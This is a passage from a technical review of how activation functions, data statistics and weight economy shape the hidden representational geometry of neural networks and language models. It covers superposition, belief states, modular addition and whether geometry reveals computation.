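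To look for clusters, Bird took every pair of unit axes, projected the patterns that lay reasonably close to their plane onto it, and overlaid the planes. With standard Tanh, the patterns gathered into narrow beams during training, mostly along the axes or the diagonals between them. With isotropic Tanh, they stayed much more evenly spread. Leaky ReLU also produced beams even though it never saturates, so the clustering does not require saturation. Isotropic Leaky ReLU did not produce them. In a deeper autoencoder, the isotropic networks formed some clusters, but these did not line up with the axes, and Bird attributes them to the data.

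Much of the evidence consists of density plots, but counts of patterns close to a plane also support it. In the networks with standard Tanh, the count rose from about 2,000 early in training to about 200,000 at the end, while it stayed near 2,000 in the isotropic networks. A random direction in 18 dimensions is close enough to be counted for about 0.2 of the 153 planes on average, and a pattern exactly along one axis is counted for 17. If nearly all patterns moved from random directions onto the axes, the count would rise about 80-fold, which is close to the reported hundredfold rise. Patterns on the diagonals are counted for only one plane each, so they could not account for a rise of this size.

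Bird also found that networks with clusters reconstructed the images somewhat less accurately, but calls this result preliminary. The clusters at other angles may be related to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky's results are consistent with this explanation, since their linear networks have neither preferred axes nor discrete codes, while their sigmoidal and ReLU networks have both. However, Bird's experiments do not test class codes directly, and a preferred axis alone cannot explain why one nonlinear network uses hundreds of units per code and another uses one.

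### What a sample of neurons would show

The activation function therefore partly determines how easy single neurons are to interpret, even when the population geometry is the same. In an analog code, each unit responds to all classes and no unit has a simple label. In a redundant code, most units have a clear label, but deleting any one of them barely affects the output. In a sparse code, a few units have clear labels and deleting one can make the network fail on a class, while nearly all the others seem irrelevant.

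This matters most when an experimenter can record only some of the neurons. Suppose a layer has 500 units, three of them class-specific outliers. A random sample of 20 units misses all three outliers 88% of the time. In those cases, the sampled units would show little class selectivity and their kernel matrix would show little class structure, although the full layer has plenty of both. With a redundant code, 20 units would usually be enough to reveal the main codes and the approximate geometry. Two layers with the same geometry can therefore appear to have different geometries when the recording is incomplete.

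Differences in single-neuron selectivity between a brain area and a model are similarly hard to interpret. *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* presents evidence, which eLife's editors judged compelling, that in networks trained on two-way classification, selectivity for category and context depends on details such as the activation function. A model whose selectivity differs from that of recorded neurons may therefore have the task right and only the activation function wrong.

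## Feature geometry in language models and other transformers

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, at every position in a text, rather than learning from a fixed set of labelled inputs. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each position, called the residual stream, and add to it layer by layer. Attention layers move information between positions, weighting them with a softmax function, which turns scores into non-negative weights that sum to 1. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately through a hidden layer of nonlinear units. Normalisation rescales each layer's input from the residual stream.

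In language models, text statistics take the place of the input layout and labels, and several groups have used them to predict the geometry of hidden representations. There is much less evidence on how the nonlinearity affects this geometry, and the clearest example comes from a toy model.

### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced this model in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is a number that says how strongly some property is present in the input, and most features are absent most of the time. The network squeezes n features into m < n hidden dimensions and then tries to restore them:

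h = Wx,  x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here the nonlinearity acts on the output, while the hidden layer is linear. It still determines how the hidden layer arranges the features.

An example with two features and one hidden dimension shows why. Each feature is independently nonzero with probability p, in which case its value is uniform between 0 and 1. The network can store the two features in opposite directions, h = x₁ − x₂, and output ReLU(h) for the first and ReLU(−h) for the second. If only one feature is present, both outputs are exact. If both are present and x₁ is larger, the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and 0, and each is wrong by x₂. The total squared error is then twice the square of the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, and both features are present with probability p², so the expected squared error is p²/3.

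Alternatively, the network can keep x₁ and always output the mean, p/2, for x₂. The loss is then the variance of x₂, which is p/3 − p²/4. The two losses are equal when 7p/12 = 1/3, or p = 4/7.

| p | Opposite directions, ReLU | Keep one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

A linear readout loses the advantage because it can't set negative values to zero. Its first output is x₁ − x₂ plus a constant, so x₂ adds error to it even when x₂ is the only feature present. The total error is twice that of keeping one feature. Halving the outputs reduces the error to that of keeping one feature, but no lower, however rare the features are.

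The threshold also depends on how much each feature matters. If errors on the second feature count a tenth as much as errors on the first, storing both features beats dropping the second only when p is below 0.16.

Elhage and colleagues trained such models and found sharp transitions of this kind. One model had to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When all features were always present, it gave each of the two most important features its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon. With a linear readout, the model always kept only as many features as it had dimensions.

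When a single feature is active, ReLU removes its effect on every feature at an angle of 90° or more. In two dimensions, at most four directions can all be at least 90° apart, and they form two opposite pairs. Adding a fifth direction forces some angles below 90°. In a pentagon, neighbours are 72° apart, so each active feature raises its neighbours' outputs by 0.31 times its own value, and the network needs a negative bias to suppress this interference.

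Elhage and colleagues changed the sparsity and the readout and retrained the model, so their results are causal evidence that both shape the geometry. They consider it very unclear how much of this geometry carries over to real networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model with equally important features. It distinguishes a phase in which the represented features are at right angles to each other from one in which they overlap while the model still leaves others out.

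Both studies draw the features independently, but the words in a text depend strongly on each other. If two features always occur together with the same value, it is best to store them in the same direction. Each can then be recovered exactly as half their sum, whereas opposite directions would cancel them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) compressed lists of the words that occur in passages of internet text. They conclude that, for realistic data, it is incomplete to describe interference as something ReLU filters out. Their models arranged words in semantic clusters and cycles, more often when trained with weight decay.

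### Circles, lines and maps from word counts

Language models represent the months of the year on a circle and historical years along a curve, and a linear readout can recover the latitude and longitude of cities from their representations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives this geometry from how often words occur near each other.

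They start from word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from these counts alone. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together and Pᵢ the frequency of word i. Earlier work had shown that the inner products of the learned vectors approximate the matrix

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) ≈ log( Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ ),

which is positive for words that occur together more often than chance. With enough dimensions and no negative eigenvalues, M is therefore the kernel matrix of the embeddings. With fewer dimensions, the model keeps the modes with the largest eigenvalues. This is the square-root rule for linear networks again: if M is the table of targets, the target kernel is M², and its square root is M. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also builds on the exact solution by Saxe and colleagues and describes concepts as principal components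 of the training statistics.

The key assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that M depends only on how far apart two words are in time or space. Take the four seasons and suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.2 for opposite seasons. Any matrix with this cyclic pattern has the same eigenvectors:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1 + 2 · 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.2, which centring removes
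- (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 1 − 2 · 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.2

The middle two eigenvectors place the seasons at the corners of a square, in calendar order. The last eigenvector lifts alternate corners off the plane, as in the lifted square of the earlier sections. The middle two have larger eigenvalues than the last because neighbouring seasons are more similar than opposite ones. If all pairs of seasons were equally similar, these three eigenvalues would be equal and the seasons would be equidistant.

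For more points on the cycle, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines that complete one or more whole turns per year. If M falls off exponentially with distance, as Karkada and colleagues find for months and years, the variance of the n-turn pair is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ is the decay length in half-years. For σ = 1 and many points, the one-turn pair, which forms the basic circle, holds 59% of the variance after centring. The faster waves appear as ripples when more than two dimensions are plotted.

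Historical years don't wrap around, so the waves no longer fit a whole number of times into the range, and the years form an open curve instead of a circle. For places, the leading components vary slowly across the map. A few slow waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear readout can recover a date or a coordinate.

Karkada and colleagues tested the predictions on embeddings of 25,000 words from English Wikipedia and on the residual stream of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Both showed the predicted circle of months and open curve of years. The leading components for the 48 contiguous US states also matched the predictions in these models and in a text-embedding model. Some deviations had recognisable causes. The curve of years in the Wikipedia embeddings had kinks at the two world wars, which are the subject of unusually many articles. The other meaning of "May" distorted the circle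 in the word embeddings, but in Gemma the months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made the meaning clear.

They then set the co-occurrences between months to their chance level, which removed the entries from which the theory derived the circle. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. The circle survived because other words also vary with the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". The circle also survived in a reduced matrix containing only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not when number words replaced the seasonal ones. Season affects so many words that its eigenvalues grow with the vocabulary, so changing the 144 entries between months hardly affects them.

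These interventions provide causal evidence only for word embeddings. The agreement with Gemma is correlational, because nobody retrained that model on altered text. A circle could form for other reasons in a model that predicts each token from a long context.

The same approach explains why some attributes have parallel coding directions, as in the analogy "king is to queen as man is to woman". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) treats words as combinations of discrete attributes. Suppose the co-occurrence of two words, relative to chance, is multiplied by 1.5 for each attribute they share and by 0.5 for each on which they differ. With two attributes, embeddings built from these ratios also encode the interaction between the attributes, with half the variance of each attribute, so the parallelism score is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.33. Taking the logarithm of the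 ratios turns the product into a sum, which removes the interaction and raises the score to 1. Consistent with this, the paper finds that analogies emerge much more robustly when embeddings are built from the logarithm.

### Belief states

Counts of word pairs leave out the order of words and everything that depends on more than two of them. A second line of theory takes the whole sequence into account, but needs a data source whose hidden workings are known. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who knows the model but sees only the tokens can keep a belief state η, the probability of each hidden state. After token x, the belief becomes

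η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)·1)

where T(x) contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

One of their example processes emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. If an observer starts in the middle and sees "10", the next bit is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. An observer who sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. Both observers therefore make the same next-token prediction. But if the next token is 0, the first observer expects a 1 after it and the second expects a 0. A network that merged the two cases would lose information needed to predict the token after next.

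The theory therefore predicts that hidden activity reflects the belief state rather than just the next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers and fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the correct beliefs. For Mess3, a process with three hidden states, the beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in a plane of the 64-dimensional residual stream. The fractal emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

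In another process, many of the 36 belief states share the same next-token prediction. Distances in the fitted representation tracked distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than distances between predictions (R² = 0.31). This geometry appeared only in the combined activity of all layers, not in any single layer.

This evidence is correlational, and Shai and colleagues note that they did not test whether the network updates beliefs. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The task alone therefore can't explain the linear geometry, and training must favour it.

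### How attention bends the geometry

The nonlinearity of attention shapes an intermediate geometry that differs from the final one. A correct belief update multiplies the evidence from successive tokens, but an attention layer can only add contributions from different positions. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the best belief that such a sum can express. For Mess3, a token n places back contributes in proportion to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. At x = 0.15, the weights for the first three places back are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. In one-layer transformers, the activity after attention formed the fractal this formula predicts, and the feed-forward layer then warped it into the fractal of correct beliefs.

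When x is above 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative, so the contributions must alternate in sign. A single attention head cannot produce this alternation because softmax weights can't be negative. As predicted, models with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions, and adding a second head fixed both problems. Since this was an intervention, it is causal evidence that the non-negativity of softmax limits the geometry. Piotrowski and colleagues did not determine the mathematical form of the feed-forward warp.

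Architecture seems to matter less in the final layers. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found matching belief geometry in transformers and in recurrent networks, including LSTMs, but a poor fit in untrained networks. Although standard LSTMs use sigmoid and tanh functions, the comparison can't establish that saturation makes no difference, because it fits a separate linear map to each network, which hides the differences in variance that target alignment depends on.

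Structure in the data source can also reduce the number of dimensions a representation needs. If a sequence depends on five independent processes with three hidden states each, a belief over all their combinations needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers learn the separate beliefs, in orthogonal subspaces, even when they have enough dimensions for the joint belief. When the processes cannot be separated exactly, transformers still learn a separated representation first and add dimensions later in training. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to two processes that influence each other, and recovers both beliefs linearly with an R² of at least 0.992. The representations in both papers resemble the abstract codes that feedforward networks learn from many tasks with shared variables,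 although next-token prediction provides no separate labels for the variables.

### From toy sequences to language models

Natural text has no known set of hidden states to compare a model's representations with. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids this problem by steering a teacher model through a ring of eight hidden states while it writes, then training a student on the text. The student's residual stream linearly encoded the belief about the current state. Much of this requires no knowledge of the ring, though, because the text gradually reveals the active state. A control model that had seen the same eight states came within about 0.08 of the student's R². The paper attributes the remaining difference to the student having learned how the states follow one another.

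Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six existing open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models' weights did not change, so any geometry specific to a sequence had to form as the model read it. Linear readouts recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

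In two of the four families of processes, the activity contained clearly more information about the beliefs than the next-token probabilities or their logarithms could explain. In Mess3, the beliefs and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear readout can separate them. Part of the high R² is also nonspecific, since readouts were often surprisingly good even from activity produced by simpler sequences, in which each letter depended on at most the previous one.

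Balcells and colleagues then replaced the part of the activity that encodes the belief, at the last ten positions, with the code for another belief. The models' predictions shifted to those implied by the new belief, most reliably when the edit was in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief did not produce this shift. The edited activity therefore influences the output, which earlier correlational studies had not shown. It is still unclear whether the models use the belief itself, because changing a belief usually also changes the next-token probabilities it contains. In further tests that changed the belief but kept those probabilities fixed, the change carried over to later layers, but its influence on predictions beyond the next token is unresolved. The tests also used processes chosen because the models predict them well.

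### Modular addition: two ways to use a circle

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by n, as on a clock face. Small transformers learn to place the numbers on circles, with a at angle ka, where k is 2π/n times a whole number. Two networks with the same circular embeddings can then compute the answer in different ways, which *The Clock and the Pizza* named.

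A Clock network adds the angles to get the point at angle k(a + b), so all pairs with the same answer map to the same point. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that this requires multiplying embedding coordinates together, which attention can do.

A Pizza network averages the two points instead. The average lies at angle k(a + b)/2, and its signed distance from the centre is cos(k(a − b)/2). For n = 12 and k = 30°, these are some of the pairs whose answer is 4:

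| Pair | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 60° | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 60° | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 8 and 8 | 240° | 1 |
| 5 and 11 | none | 0 |

Pairs with the same answer lie along a line through the centre, on both sides of it. Opposite points need the same output, as in XOR, so no linear readout can solve the task from here. The feed-forward layer has to double the angle, which sends both 60° and 240° to 120°. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the resulting score for a candidate answer c is

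|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)).

The first factor, which a Clock network lacks, makes the score weak for pairs such as 5 and 11. Networks combine several values of k, so a pair with a weak score for one value can have a strong score for another.

The available nonlinearity affects which solution is easier. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) points out that Clock requires multiplication but Pizza only absolute values, which ReLU provides as ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). A layer of Tanh units without biases could not compute absolute values, because it always gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs. This limitation comes from the function's symmetry around zero, not from saturation. The attention mechanism also matters. Small transformers with constant attention weights, which cannot form the products that Clock requires, learned the Pizza solution.

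Researchers disagree about how different the two solutions are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both implement an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which each group of units narrows down the answer, but only the groups together determine it. Once the inputs were reordered, units from a Pizza network looked almost the same as those of the simpler kind. This comparison of unit responses is correlational and describes the algorithm at a coarser level than the geometry does.

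*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) varied the activation function in the feed-forward layer of a one-layer transformer. With a sine function, the network reached high test accuracy from substantially fewer examples than with ReLU or GELU. Because sine is periodic, a unit can compute a periodic function of a + b directly. The experiment shows that the activation function affects accuracy, but it did not compare the hidden geometries.

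### Tanh and ReLU inside a transformer

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing the hidden geometry of otherwise identical language models trained with Tanh and with ReLU. We therefore don't know whether the central finding of Alleman and colleagues holds in language models.

Their argument about slopes suggests what to expect from GELU, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) lists among the functions common in feed-forward layers. GELU is u·Φ(u), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At u = 2 its slope is 1.09, compared with 1 for ReLU and 0.07 for Tanh. GELU therefore behaves like a smoothed ReLU, and it should preserve or strengthen a unit's preference among the inputs its readout favours.

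Gated units multiply two linear functions of the input after passing one of them, the gate, through a nonlinearity. Shazeer found that they improve on ReLU and GELU in some cases. During training, each input changes the ungated function's weights in proportion to the gate's value for that input. Inputs with large gate values therefore have the most influence on what the unit learns, which should also favour specialisation. A gated unit can also supply the multiplication that the Clock solution needs. No published comparison appears to have tested these predictions on the geometry of a trained language model.

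Most comparisons of activation functions in transformers measure prediction quality. For example, *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) reports a perplexity of 73.8 with GELU and 77.6 with ReLU (lower is better). Two models with these perplexities could differ in geometry in almost any way.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) comes closest to the missing experiment, but it studies untrained networks with random weights. In a stack of feed-forward layers without normalisation or residual connections, ReLU makes the patterns for different inputs more alike with each layer, while Tanh keeps their average similarity at zero. For unrelated inputs, the similarity after one ReLU layer is 1/π, or about 0.32. With normalisation and residual connections, the similarity still rises with depth, but more slowly.

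Much of this effect comes from the mean activation pattern that inputs share in ReLU layers, which centring removes. For example, equidistant inputs stay equidistant in a wide random layer of either kind. The similarity before centring can still affect training, because nearly parallel patterns are harder for the next layer to separate.

A test in trained models would also have to measure the hidden units of the feed-forward layer just after the nonlinearity, because the theory of saturating and rectifying units concerns those activations. Nearly all the results on months, maps and beliefs come from the residual stream, to which each feed-forward layer adds only a linear readout of its hidden units. Two models could differ clearly in their hidden units but hardly at all in their residual streams.

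## Whether geometry shows what a network computes

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers compare hidden geometries to find out how a brain area or a network performs its task. They treat similar geometry as evidence of similar computation, which assumes that a network's function (its map from inputs to outputs) constrains the geometry of its hidden layer, and that the measured geometry reflects what the network uses to produce its outputs. In networks simple enough to analyse completely, neither assumption holds in general. Both become more plausible when something, such as a penalty on large weights, limits how the network can carry out its function.

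### One linear function, almost any geometry

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every pair of weight matrices that lets a two-layer linear network fit a dataset as well as possible. Many of these pairs compute exactly the same function, because the readout can compensate for any invertible change of the hidden layer.

Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden geometries. Suppose four one-hot inputs have the labels 1, 1, −1 and −1. One network copies the inputs into four hidden units and reads them out with weights 1, 1, −1 and −1. Another uses a single hidden unit with input weights of 0.71, 0.71, −0.71 and −0.71 and a readout weight of 1.41. Both give the same output for every input, but the first keeps the inputs equidistant, with a target alignment of 0.577, while the second collapses them onto the labels, with a target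 alignment of 1. For a task with a hierarchy of items, Braun and colleagues found weights that arranged the hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant without changing the function. Conversely, changing only the readout weights W₂ gives a new function with the same hidden geometry.

Braun and colleagues tested how this affects standard comparisons by letting networks drift at random through weights that all solved the task. They measured how well a linear regression could predict one network's hidden activity from another's. The scores were only slightly higher when the two networks computed the same function, and depended much more on whether each network's hidden layer also carried information irrelevant to the task. Correlations between kernel matrices fluctuated unpredictably during the drift.

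Minimising the size of the weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², removes this freedom. The kernel matrix is then unique and follows the formula for balanced weights, K = Xᵀ(GᵀG)^½X. Minimising the hidden activity along with the readout weights, ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², also gives a unique kernel. For linearly independent inputs, it is the square root of the target kernel, even if the inputs are correlated. Both minimisations give the same kernel when the inputs are whitened. Otherwise, a network that minimises one quantity can compute the same function as a network that minimises the other, but with a different geometry.

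Networks that compute the same function make the same predictions on all data, including noisy inputs, so good performance on new data doesn't favour either economical geometry. But their errors can differ when the weights are noisy. Braun and colleagues show that, with the noise suitably scaled in each layer, the expected error grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². In the four-input example, this sum is 8 for the network that copies its inputs and 4 for the one that collapses them. A task-specific geometry can therefore reduce error in a system with unreliable connections.

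Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units trained on handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. Preserving these predictions is much easier than preserving the network's whole function.

### Adding, duplicating and scaling features

A nonlinear network has less freedom, because mixing the summed inputs of its units usually gives features that no readout can turn back into the old ones. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how much freedom remains in networks with one hidden layer. They studied parameter symmetries, which are changes of the weights that leave the output the same for every possible input. Besides reordering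 the units, these include:

- multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its readout weights by the same number
- reversing the signs of all of a Tanh unit's weights
- splitting a unit into copies that share its readout weights
- adding units whose readout weights are zero, or copies of a unit whose readout weights cancel
- exchanging ReLU units that face in opposite directions, which is possible because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, a linear function

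In this context, a feature is one unit's list of responses to all the inputs, or a row of the activity matrix H. Theiss and colleagues prove that every symmetry they consider changes the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or scaling features, or by undoing these operations. The effect on geometry is then easy to follow. If rⱼ is the column of responses of unit j, the kernel matrix before centring is

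K = r₁r₁ᵀ + r₂r₂ᵀ + …

so each unit makes its own contribution. Multiplying a unit's responses by c multiplies its contribution by c², and making k copies multiplies it by k.

For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues split this sum into an essential and an auxiliary part. A ReLU unit bends the function along the boundary where its summed input is zero. For all units that share a boundary, they add up the readout weights, each multiplied by the length of the vector of that unit's input weights and bias. If the total isn't zero, the function bends there, and every equivalent network needs at least one unit with this boundary. These units form the essential part of the kernel. If the total is zero, the bends cancel and the units belong to the auxiliary part, though they may still add a linear component to the output.

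The function therefore determines which boundaries must be present but not how much each one contributes to the kernel. With Tanh units, the only rescaling that preserves the function is a change of sign, but one can still duplicate units or add unused ones. Every feature of the smallest Tanh network appears, up to sign, in every Tanh network that computes the same function, so a linear readout can always recover it, though its share of the variance can be arbitrarily small.

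Theiss and colleagues then asked how much this freedom can change a similarity score. They took a fixed reference kernel, which could come from a brain recording, and correlated its entries above the diagonal with those of the kernel of every equivalent ReLU network of a given width. The range of possible correlations grows with width up to a limit that is the same for every function. The auxiliary features can be arbitrarily large, so they can outweigh whatever the function requires. If the inputs are affinely independent, as they usually are in a small set of high-dimensional images, the correlation with any reference can come arbitrarily close to 1 or to −1.

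A network may need to be very wide for this. The proof guarantees the full range for a network with P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more units than the smallest equivalent network, where P is the number of inputs. That is 44 extra units for 10 inputs and 4,949 for 100, although fewer can be enough. The result describes what is possible, not what training is likely to produce.

### Unused units in an XOR network

Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with ReLU networks that have two hidden units and solve XOR on the square. Training from 1,000 random starts succeeded 296 times and gave six types of solution in two families. One family responds to the difference between the two input coordinates, p and q, and the other to their sum. The table shows one network from each family, rescaled to give whole numbers.

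| Unit | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A: ReLU(q − p) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Network A: ReLU(q − p + 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Network B: ReLU(p + q + 2) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Network B: ReLU(p + q) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network A outputs 2 times its first unit, minus its second unit, plus 1. Network B outputs its first unit, minus 2 times its second unit, minus 1. Both output −1 for the first two inputs and 1 for the other two, but they are different functions, since A outputs −1 at the centre of the square and B outputs 1. The entries above the diagonal of the kernel matrix are 4, 0, 8, 0, 8 and 0 for A, and 0, 8, 8, 0, 0 and 4 for B. The correlation between these two sets of entries is −0.03.

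We can add a third unit, ReLU(p + q + 2), to A with a readout weight of zero, so that it never affects the output. This unit adds 0, 8, 8, 0, 0 and 4 to the kernel entries above the diagonal, the same values as the entries of B. Duplicating the unit and then doubling the input weights and biases of both copies makes this contribution eight times as large.

| Network A | Correlation with B | Correlation with the original A |
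|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.03 | 1 |
| One unused unit added | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Unused unit duplicated | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Input weights and biases of both copies doubled | 0.99 | 0.09 |

By the last row, A looks almost identical to B, which computes a different function, and almost unrelated to the original A, although A's own function hasn't changed. Centring the kernels doesn't help, since the centred alignment with B still rises from 0.01 to 0.97.

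### The network with the smallest weights

The unused units in this example raise the sum of squared weights and biases, excluding the output offset, from 13 in the original A to 61 in the expanded A. Theiss and colleagues show that choosing the network with the smallest weights among equivalent ReLU networks removes the auxiliary part of the kernel, provided that the essential units can also supply the linear part of the function.

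Because of the scaling symmetry, the function fixes the product of a single essential unit's two lengths, the length of its input weights and bias and the length of its readout weights. The sum of their squares is smallest when the two lengths are equal. The unit's contribution to the kernel is then proportional to this product, which is also the size of the bend the unit adds to the function. Units with no effect on the function shrink to zero. Copies may remain, but together they contribute as much as a single unit would. For network A, the smallest possible sum of squares is 10.6, and the corresponding kernel again has a correlation of 1 with the original A's kernel above the diagonal.

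The geometry selected in this way is not always unique. Theiss and colleagues give the example of a tent-shaped function of one input, which rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Three right-facing ReLU units can produce it, and three left-facing units can do so with equally small weights. At x = 2, all three right-facing units respond but none of the left-facing ones do, so the two kernel matrices differ. With six or more units, a network can also mix the two solutions in any proportion. A linear-independence condition on the bends excludes such cases. All six XOR solutions satisfy it, and adding units does not change their smallest-weight geometry.

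Choosing the smallest weights gives each function a single geometry, but A and B compute different functions, so their geometries still differ and the correlation above the diagonal stays at −0.03. Researchers usually know only that two networks agree on a set of test inputs, which is a much weaker condition than computing the same function on all inputs.

### Whether training finds the smallest weights

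Neither set of theorems assumes a learning algorithm, but Braun and colleagues cite evidence that gradient descent favours certain economical solutions. The linear networks in the earlier sections are a clear example. When trained from small starting weights, they reach the square-root geometry, which is the geometry with the smallest weights when inputs are uncorrelated.

ReLU networks trained this way should often come close too. Gradient descent in very small steps conserves the difference between the sum of a ReLU unit's squared input weights, including its bias, and the sum of its squared readout weights. If all weights start small, each unit's input and readout weights therefore stay nearly balanced as it grows, and units that aren't used for the task remain small. However, two large units can still cancel each other. Optimisers such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately,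 don't conserve the difference exactly.

Weight decay favours small weights more directly, but it can take a long time to change the geometry. In the four-point experiment, ReLU units kept regrouping after the network had fitted its data. With large starting weights and no weight decay, a network may keep many features that its output doesn't need. Alleman and colleagues also froze the readout weights in their main experiments, which prevents units from balancing their input and readout weights.

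Braun and colleagues provide some evidence that trained ReLU networks are economical in this sense. They trained eight networks on handwritten digits from small starting weights, then added unused units, duplicated units or rescaled units without changing the function each network computed. Noise in the weights harmed the altered networks more than the originals, though it did less harm to those with duplicated units because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. The comparison covers only these alterations, so it doesn't show that the trained networks had the smallest possible weights.

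The theorems of Theiss and colleagues cover only one hidden layer and the listed symmetries, and they don't show that these symmetries account for every way to implement a function. Deeper networks have more freedom. For example, the geometry in an intermediate layer can collapse. Any additional freedom would strengthen the negative result, because it could only widen the range of possible geometries. It could weaken the uniqueness result if it allowed another network with equally small weights but a different kernel.

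### Simple features take up most of the variance

Even in an economical network, the features that dominate the geometry need not be the ones that matter most for the output. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several independent properties of each input, with a separate output for each property. In their first experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs. It was trained to compute the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is hard. It learned to compute both perfectly, including on inputs left out of training.

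Both answers come from the last hidden layer through the same kind of linear readout. Yet according to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one.

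This imbalance also distorts comparisons between networks, because high-variance directions dominate kernel alignment. Lampinen and colleagues measured representational similarity and found that a network that computed both features scored as very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, but very different from one that computed only the hard feature.

Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, though the easy feature still dominated. The rest appears to arise because a nonlinear feature can be computed in several ways. For example, XOR can be computed as "one or the other, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these need different intermediate features. The gap vanished when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted the variance due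 to any combination of the four relevant inputs.

Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them, although the network output both correctly. The bias toward easy features appeared with both Tanh and rectifying units, so it is separate from the difference that Alleman and colleagues describe.

There are exceptions. Hard features had a slight advantage at the end of training with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly silences units. In one image task, convolutional networks without residual connections favoured colour, the easiest feature, while ResNets favoured shape, the hardest. So one can't correct for the bias by assuming it always has the same direction.

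### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe is a decoder trained to read a variable from hidden activity. Its success shows that the information is present in a form the decoder can use, but not that training the network put it there. In the experiment with 32 inputs, a linear decoder could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

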